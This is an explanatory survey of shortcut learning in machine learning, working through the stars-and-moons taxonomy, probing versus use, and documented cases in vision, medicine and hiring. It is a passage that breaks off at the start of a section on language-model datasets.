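# Shortcut learning in machine learning, and whether narrow tasks and diverse input expose it

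## What a shortcut is, and why an ordinary test cannot see it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gives right answers for reasons its makers did not intend. Such a model scores well on examples like those it learned from, but fails when something incidental about the examples changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the most widely used account of the subject, argued that many seemingly unrelated failures in image recognition, language processing, game-playing agents and automated hiring were symptoms of this one problem.

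Animals do it too. In the early 1900s a German horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in 1907 that Hans was right in 50 of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps neared the right number. Researchers still call the same behaviour in a model a Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues add a story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was odd, because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. (The story comes from a personal communication, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.)

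### Training data, labels and two kinds of test

Most of the models in this literature learn from labelled examples. Someone collects a large set of inputs, such as photographs, and labels each one with the answer the model should give. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The result is a decision rule, a relation between input and output. Nobody writes this rule down, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards. The people who set the task intend a particular rule, but they can convey it only through the examples they choose.

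A model could match the labels by memorising the examples, so developers shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. Because the split is random, the two parts differ only by sampling noise. This is a same-distribution test, known in papers as an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". In a shifted test, known in papers as an out-of-distribution or o.o.d. test, the examples differ systematically from the training data. For example, a model trained on photographs might be tested on drawings, or a model that reads medical scans might be tested on scans from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

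Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets protects well against memorising, but not against a coincidence found throughout the data, because both sets will contain it.

### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

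They use the example to sort decision rules into four nested sets. The largest holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does. The second holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these are overfitted, meaning that they give the right answers for the training pictures but the wrong answers for new ones, and the held-out test exists to catch them. The third holds the rules that also pass this same-distribution test. For stars and moons there are at least three: a model can go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The fourth contains only the intended rule, shape, which still works when the objects move or change size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-distribution test but fails a test on shifted data, as the position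 and pixel-count rules do here.

Overfitting and shortcuts therefore need different remedies. An overfitted model has learned quirks of particular examples, and testing it on new examples from the same source reveals the problem. A shortcut relies on a regularity that holds throughout the source, so the model also does well on new examples from that source, and a test set ten times larger would only estimate the same misleading score more precisely.

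Nothing in the training set-up favoured shape over position. This is the main point of The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument by three of the same researchers. Both rules met every training requirement, so there was no reason to expect the network to settle on shape. People expect it to because they go by shape themselves. The general condition, in which data and goal fit several rules equally well, is called underspecification. The network's design also mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

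A shifted test exposes only the shortcuts whose cues it disturbs, a cue being any feature of the input that helps to predict the answer. If the test varies the size of the stars and moons, a model that counts pixels will fail, but a model that relies on position will still get a perfect score. Whether a model passes in this taxonomy therefore depends on which shifted test someone has thought to use.

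### Cows on grass, in numbers

In the field's stock example, image classifiers that recognise cows in pastures often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. An example with invented numbers shows how an ordinary test can miss such failures.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of other animals, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the other animals do not. A rule that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass classifies 475 cows and 475 other animals correctly, so it scores 95%. If half the cows and half the other animals stood on grass, the same rule would score 50%, no better than chance. If 5% of the cows and 95% of the other animals stood on grass, it would score 5%.

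Real models rarely rely on a single cue, so the table also includes a mixed rule that uses the animal in six out of ten photographs and the grass in the other four.

| Decision rule | Ordinary test | Balanced backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Animal in 60% of photographs, grass in the rest | 98% | 80% | 62% |
| Animal only, never mistaken | 100% | 100% | 100% |

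The three rules' scores differ by at most five points on the ordinary test and by as much as 95 on the reversed one. A developer who saw 98% would have little reason to suspect that the model was classifying four in ten photographs by the grass. The ordinary test can even rank the rules in the wrong order. A model that always goes by the animal but misidentifies it in 6% of cases would score 94%, below the grass detector.

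The reversed test can also distinguish a model that follows the wrong signal from one that has learned nothing. On balanced backgrounds, both the grass rule and a model that had learned nothing would score 50%. A model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 on the reversed test must be following some signal. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses the same design to study robot controllers that take instructions in words. The training data pair task A with an irrelevant visual cue A, and task B with cue B, and the test swaps the pairs. Besides counting successes, the researchers count how often the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training instead of the one in the instruction. This "shortcut rate" separates a robot that is following the wrong signal from one that attempts the right task but performs it badly.

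The ordinary test in the cow example does contain evidence of the shortcut. In 50 of the 1,000 photographs the background doesn't match the animal, and the grass rule gets all 50 wrong, but its overall accuracy is still 95%. Scoring the cows off grass separately would reveal an accuracy of zero, but a tester would have to suspect the grass first. Real datasets have similar imbalances. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) notes that 95% of the pictures of blond people in CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, show women. Models that learn hair colour from CelebA tend to use gender as well. The stars and moons were a harder case because position and shape always matched, so no way of dividing up the ordinary test would have exposed the shortcut.

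### Present, encoded, used

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "shortcut" only for cases where a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Discussions of shortcuts often fail to separate this from two other claims, that a correlation exists in the data and that the model's internal workings carry information about a cue. Neither of those shows that the model's answers depend on the cue.

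Their running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds live near water, so the correlation between bird and background exists in the world. Careless data collection can add correlations that don't exist outside the dataset, for instance if every waterbird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature. Either kind of correlation gives a model the opportunity for a shortcut, but the model may not use it.

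Showing that a network uses information is harder than showing that it encodes it. A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer, called the input's internal representation. To find out what information these numbers contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some property, such as a patient's sex, from the numbers alone. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it.

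A probe can recover information that a network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit computes *i* + *j*, a second computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. The output copies only the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, yet deleting that unit would not change the output. A probe can also take a shortcut itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for a word's part of speech may be detecting how common the word is, since the two are correlated.

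One way to check whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see whether the answers change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for language models, and found that a probe's high accuracy in detecting a property did not mean that the model used that property for its main task. In medicine, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked how to establish whether a model that encodes a patient's race or sex also uses it.

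Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 chest X-rays from one American hospital to test whether models use the patient characteristics they encode. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A probe could tell a patient's sex from the models' representations with an AUROC of 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed that information and trained a new classifier to detect findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart, the classifier's AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read from the representations, with a probe AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 patient characteristics. An auditor who looked only at the probe results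 would therefore have been more concerned about sex than about heart failure.

Showing that a classifier doesn't use a characteristic is harder than showing that its representations encode it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method removed only what a linear formula can extract, and that a more flexible classifier could still predict sex from the cleaned representations with an AUROC of 0.97. The tiny drop for sex therefore shows only that the classifier made little use of the linear part of the signal. A check on five of the characteristics with a non-linear removal method gave the same order, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the method.

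A skin-cancer experiment in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how all three claims differ. The researchers trained one classifier on ordinary images (the clean network) and another on images in which they had pasted a microscope-lens artefact onto 40% of the melanomas. They then examined both networks with pictures that contained the artefact. The early layers of both encoded it, simply because it was visible in the pictures. It faded in the later layers of the clean network but persisted to the output of the other. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between artefact and melanoma in the audit pictures, a probe attributed increasing importance to the artefact in the clean network, up to 12% of the total, although the artefact had never appeared in that network's training data. The probe was picking up the correlation in the audit pictures. The researchers'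 alternative method, which estimates what each cue explains after accounting for the other cues and the diagnosis, kept the figure below 1%.

Language models show the same gap, though less clearly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the internal numbers of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. The researchers split those numbers into thousands of separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Across repeated runs on resampled data, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%, so the features that mattered only to the probe had some effect on the model's answers.

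For images there is a more direct measure of use: edit the cue out of the picture and watch the prediction. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where $z_c(x)$ is the score that the model gives its chosen class for picture $x$, and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same picture without cue $q$, say a waterbird with the water gone. A positive difference means that the model was leaning on the cue, even if its final answer stays the same. That last part matters, because a shortcut can prop up an answer for a long time before it flips one.

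Wang and Lu also tried to remove the cue partway through the computation, by replacing the internal numbers at the cue's location with those from the edited picture. This undid the cue's effect in early layers but not in later ones, because by then its influence had spread to other parts of the representation. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shallow layers contribute to shortcut learning mostly by encoding the unintended cue, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the intended one.

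### Who decides that a correlation is spurious

All of this assumes that someone has already sorted the cues into intended and unintended ones. A link with an unintended cue is usually called "spurious", which is a technical term in statistics. There, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. That meaning fits machine learning poorly, because a correlation can be spurious in this sense and still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night sky, which rise and fall together because the moon drives both. This correlation is stable, so someone could predict the tide from moonlight fairly well.

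Bell and Wang read 65 papers to see what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". They took 49 from a random sample of search results and chose the other 16 because other papers cite them often. They found four meanings. A correlation might be spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it will not hold in new data, because a person would not use it, or because relying on it does harm. Many of the papers define the term loosely and use one or more of these ideas to explain why the problem is worth solving.

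A correlation can hold in new data and still cause harm, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on which meaning is used. Groups that suffer a lot of abuse online are often named in abusive messages, so the link between naming such a group and abuse is real and likely to hold in new data. But a filter that relies on this link will flag harmless messages in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Likeness to human reasoning is no safer as a standard, since hospitals may want a diagnostic model precisely because it notices what doctors miss, as Geirhos and colleagues also concede.

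Relevance depends on which labels a dataset uses, although it looks like the most solid of the four. Bell and Wang reproduce a picture from ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition, that shows an angler holding up a catch. Its label is "tench", a kind of fish. The angler counts as background only because ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels includes "tench" but not "angler" or "person".

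Formal definitions move this choice elsewhere without removing it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer *y* that the core part lacks. Once the model is in use, it carries none:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(in use)}$$

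This definition is precise, but it depends on what "in use" will look like, which someone has to decide or guess. It also leaves out the stars and moons example. Shape fully determines the answer there, so position adds no information beyond shape, even in training, and would not count as a spurious feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead calls a feature a shortcut only relative to another feature, judging by how the model performs on examples where the two conflict. This covers the stars and moons, but someone must still choose which two features to compare.

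Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", but say that people often have firm expectations about it. Steinmann and colleagues show that a small change in the purpose of the task can change those expectations. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the purpose is to classify birds by their own features, but it is the evidence if the purpose is to classify them by habitat. In the second case, a model that relied on beaks and feet would be taking the shortcut.

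## Documented cases in vision, medicine and hiring

### Horses with copyright tags, and animals in new places

From 2005 to 2012, computer-vision researchers competed in the annual PASCAL VOC challenge to build programs that could identify which of a fixed list of objects a photograph contained. The organisers gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and many of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organisers and competitors overlooked the tags for years, even though a winning method was using such accidental features of the data to classify pictures.

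In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two programs that both recognised horses well. They used heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the model's answer. The heat map for a neural network was brightest on the horse and its rider. The other program was an older type of classifier that works from hand-designed image statistics, and its heat map was brightest over a tag in the bottom left corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it answered "horse". Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so the shortcut explains only part of the classifier's good score on horses.

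Backgrounds are a more general source of shortcuts than the tag, because every photograph has one. Ecologists count wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Pictures from one trap share the same scenery, so a model can learn which animals go with which scenery. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues (2018) collected pictures from twenty traps in the American Southwest, trained models on some locations and tested them on others. The models did poorly at the new locations, and performance dropped more for classifiers, which name the animal, than for detectors, which find it. The paper also contains the field's stock example, the cow on the beach.

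The cue is harder to identify from the camera traps than from the edited horse pictures, because a new location changes the scenery, lighting and camera angle all at once. The drop in performance shows only that the models depended on something specific to the original locations.

Most earlier camera-trap systems had been trained and tested at the same camera locations, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), which describes a later competition. Researchers still use the twenty-trap collection. *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with photographs from the African savanna to test a model designed to handle a change of region.

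### The hospital as a cue for pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a rebuilt version of CheXNet, another team's neural network for chest X-rays, would work at a hospital outside its training data. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

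Of the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai had pneumonia in 34.2% of its X-rays and the NIH in 1.2%. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The threshold for labeling a case positive was also lower for Mount Sinai. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, and the NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

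AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random case with the disease a higher score than a random case without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of how the lungs look, will usually score the diseased case higher. The researchers tried this rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861.

A neural network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the small metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. On average, nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough on their own.

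To test whether pneumonia models used this information, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each. In every set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
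| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. When both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, this gap almost disappeared. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap was in the same direction for all four unbalanced sets.

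The better-known drop, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, overstates how much worse the model did at a new hospital. The 0.931 was inflated because telling the training hospitals apart also raised the model's score on the pooled test. When the researchers scored the pooled model on each training hospital separately, it reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital. The five engineered training sets are better evidence of harm, because with those the Indiana score itself fell from 0.732 to 0.641.

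Using data from a single hospital wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers only noticed this when they inspected the images by hand. Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts, because some cues exist in every hospital, such as the chest drains visible in many X-rays of collapsed lungs.

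### Hip fractures and the scanner

Several of the same researchers then studied hip fractures, this time changing which patients were in the test rather than testing at a new hospital. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models on 17,587 X-rays to detect fractures and to predict 19 facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures. The scanner's model was the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 1.00, followed by its brand (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority (0.79). Fractures were slightly harder to predict than any of these, at 0.78.

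The fracture detector had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. This fell to 0.67 when the researchers balanced the test set so that patient traits such as age no longer predicted a fracture. When they also balanced hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the request, it fell to 0.52, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

The last step balanced many variables together, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the scanner alone. People often retell this as a model that recognised the scanner, which goes a little further than the evidence. Age is also a real risk factor for hip fracture, and a doctor would take it into account. The objection to a model that also uses age is that the doctor, who already knows the patient's age, may count it twice without realising it.

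### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many developers took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated the resulting models, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). (A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the label, here the collection that an X-ray came from.)

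In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays from a public collection of journal figures and other online images, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. They built the models themselves because other teams had published instructions instead of trained models, so their findings are about close copies of the other teams' models. They audited hundreds of versions to allow for the randomness of training, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

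The copies did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The drop could have had causes other than shortcut learning, and the researchers checked two. To test whether the network was too complex, they tried simpler models, which had the same gap. The Spanish patients' labels came from laboratory tests and not from the X-rays, so those patients may have had fewer visible signs of disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only the cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

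The researchers first used heat maps to find the cues. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left–right markers, arrows, image corners or diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The detectors usually classified a redrawn X-ray as its new type.

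Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, four had a larger effect on the negative image and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from a few hand-picked images and don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

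DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer to train on, because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. But models trained on those data also did well on Spanish X-rays and badly on the American set. The researchers also found that some of the cues, including the patient's position, carry over between the collections, and that a model can recognise a patient's sex in both. This complicates the usual advice to test at another hospital, because a detector may keep part of its score there by using the same shortcut. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

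*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for such cues directly in the data. The researchers built detectors that respond to only one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether these could separate positive from negative cases. The detectors could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the Spanish source of positive cases that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The two findings are compatible, since a collection free of one cue can still contain others, or acquire them when combined with negative cases from elsewhere.

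These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", mainly because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. The greater harm was wasted effort. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

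### Surgical ink on moles

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. Because they compared each lesion with itself, differences between patients, hospitals or cameras could not explain the result.

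The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58. With ink, it also caught all 23 melanomas, up from 22, because the ink raised its scores for nearly every image. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the classifier cleared 97.2% of the harmless moles and still caught every melanoma.

The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which would have alarmed few people. AUROC depends on how a model ranks cases, and the ranking stays fairly intact when ink raises most scores together. But a clinic uses a fixed threshold, and many harmless moles now scored above it. The size of a drop can therefore depend heavily on which measure a researcher reports.

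The experiment leaves little doubt that the classifier responded to ink, but the reason is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training set of more than 120,000 images.

The type of error depends on the cue. Ink led to false alarms, which cause worry and unnecessary surgery. Sticking plasters could be more dangerous. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) describes them as a well-known cue in skin-cancer images, where they appear mostly beside harmless lesions. A model that learns this link could clear a melanoma because there is a plaster next to it. The paper also distinguishes objects that a person can point to, such as plasters and rulers, from slight shifts of colour or brightness between scanners. These shifts have no location in the image, so a heat map is less likely to reveal them.

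### Machines that leave a fingerprint

By 2025, medical studies often set out to measure shortcuts from the start. Two of them concern photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique in which a device sends laser pulses into the body and detects the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Researchers hope to use it to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that reduces blood flow to the legs.

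Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, found that a network could tell apart two machines of the same product line with an AUROC of 1.0. The two machines had different faults, including broken sensors and a ring-shaped pattern of noise. The researchers corrected for these as well as they could, but the network still identified the machine perfectly. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 even from a patch of calf muscle three millimetres square, as long as it had images at several wavelengths.

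They then trained networks to diagnose the disease, varying how strongly the machine predicted the diagnosis in the training data. They measured this link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the machine predicts the diagnosis perfectly. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means that one machine scanned three quarters of the patients and the other scanned three quarters of the healthy people.

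A network trained at that level did well when the test data contained the same link, and got steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. It overdiagnosed disease in people scanned on one machine and underdiagnosed it in people scanned on the other. A network trained without the link performed about equally on both machines. The bias was already noticeable at a phi of 0.25, where the split is only about five to three, and at the extreme the network's answers depended only on the machine.

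The researchers created these links deliberately by choosing which patients to include. In the full set of about 295 people, each machine had scanned roughly equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers. The study therefore shows how a shortcut could arise when hospitals pool their data, but not that one had already misled anyone. The machines were also different versions of the same model, and only one had European certification. Two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

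The same group had earlier studied a patient's sex as a cue in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), training networks on photoacoustic images from 147 people. When every patient in the training data was a man and every healthy person a woman, the network's AUROC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test than on a test with the same imbalance. Each test contained only 24 people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Sex was harder to predict from the images than which machine had taken them, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.94.

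Bender and colleagues suggest that the risk of shortcut learning depends on how easy the cue is to detect compared with the disease. In their data, the machine was perfectly detectable and the disease had an AUROC of about 0.77, so detecting the machine was the easier way for a network to match its labels. Where the disease is obvious or the machines are more alike, it might take a stronger correlation between machine and disease before a model relies on the shortcut.

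### Tools and lighting in gallbladder surgery

In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, a cut in the wrong place can seriously injure the patient. A team in Toronto has developed models that colour the surgeon's video to show where it is safe or dangerous to cut. In the training videos, experienced surgeons mostly keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, suspected that the models were using the position of the equipment to identify the safe zone. If so, a model might mark a dangerous area as safe because a trainee had moved an instrument there.

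Neither an ordinary test nor a test at another hospital could settle this. The data already came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, 94% of the images contained instruments, and skilled surgeons everywhere hold their instruments in the right place. The team also had no correct answers for the frames they most wanted to compare, because experts had labelled at most ten images from each video.

They measured consistency instead. From 23 short clips, they picked pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but little else had changed, and compared the zones the model drew in each. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical zones. The average was 0.87, and the worst clip averaged 0.67. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since no two frames are identical and an instrument hides different tissue when it moves. But when the team retrained the model on images with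 instruments pasted in random places, the average rose to 0.91 and the worst clip to 0.77. Pasting in plain black shapes of the same outline made almost no difference. This suggests that at least part of the inconsistency arose because the model had learned to link the zones to the instruments.

To test the effect of lighting, they brightened part of an image by computer. When the added light fell inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe. Retraining with random lighting reduced this to 1.5%.

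These figures measure how much the model's answers change, not how often they are wrong. The retrained model did only slightly better on the ordinary test, as the team had expected, because the test images contained the same links as the training images. The risk is probably greatest for trainees and surgeons with less control over their equipment, but the team has not yet tested the models on videos of less experienced surgeons.

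### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case outside image recognition is Amazon's hiring software, which is known from journalism; nobody has published the model or its test results. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing people who knew the project, that Amazon had spent several years building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company had trained it on a decade of résumés, most of them from men. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". By 2015 Amazon staff had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. They made the software ignore those terms but could not be sure it would not penalise others, and the company later disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters'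 sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone.

Geirhos and colleagues list this as an example of shortcut learning, and describe the model as trained on earlier human decisions. If that is right, the case differs from the medical ones in its labels. A pneumonia label records whether a patient seems to have pneumonia, so a model that relies on the hospital to predict pneumonia will eventually fail to match the labels. If past recruiters favoured men, labels taken from their decisions already contain the bias, and a model that favours men will match the labels at every office that hired in the same way. Better test data would not expose the problem unless someone also replaced the labels with a fairer measure of who would do the job well. Of the four meanings of "spurious" that Bell and Wang found, the one based on harm fits this case best.

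### The tank detector

One of the field's favourite stories about shortcut learning probably never happened. In the story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network works perfectly in the laboratory but fails in the field, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the ones without on sunny days, and it has learned to detect the weather instead. In other versions the weather is reversed, or the cue is the time of day. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of these versions and found no original study behind them. The cases below illustrate the same problem and are documented.

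| Case | Cue | Method of discovery | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse photographs | Copyright tag | Heat maps, then removing and pasting the tag | Lapuschkin and colleagues, researchers in machine learning |
| Wildlife cameras | Something local, such as scenery or lighting | Test at new camera locations | Beery and colleagues, computer-vision researchers |
| Pneumonia | Hospital | Test at a third site; training sets with engineered disease rates | Zech and colleagues, a medical and technical team that rebuilt another group's model |
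| Hip fracture | Patient traits, scanner and other hospital variables | Test sets that balanced these variables | Badgeley and colleagues, a medical and technical team |
| COVID-19 | Markers, image borders, patient position | Test on another collection, heat maps, redrawn and edited images | DeGrave and colleagues, two of them students of both medicine and computer science |
| Melanoma | Surgical ink | Photographs of the same lesions with and without ink | Winkler and colleagues, a dermatology team in Heidelberg |
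| Artery disease | Individual imaging machine | Varying the link between machine and disease | Bender and colleagues, imaging researchers and hospital doctors |
| Artery disease | Patient's sex | Varying the link between sex and disease | Knopp and colleagues, from the same group |
| Gallbladder surgery | Position of instruments, direction of light | Comparing near-identical frames; simulated lighting | Protserov and colleagues, who had developed earlier models for the task |
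| Hiring at Amazon | Words and colleges associated with women | Internal checks, never published | Amazon's own staff, according to Reuters |

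## Documented cases in language models and agents

### Sentence pairs solved from one sentence

In the late 2010s, a standard way to test language understanding was to show a model two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. If the first sentence describes a man playing guitar on a stage, then "a man is performing" follows, "the man is asleep" contradicts it, and "the man is famous" could be true or false. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so the second sentence alone should be of little use in predicting it.

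Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the right answer for 67% of the pairs in SNLI, the best-known natural language inference dataset, and about 53% in MultiNLI, a more varied successor. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about a third.

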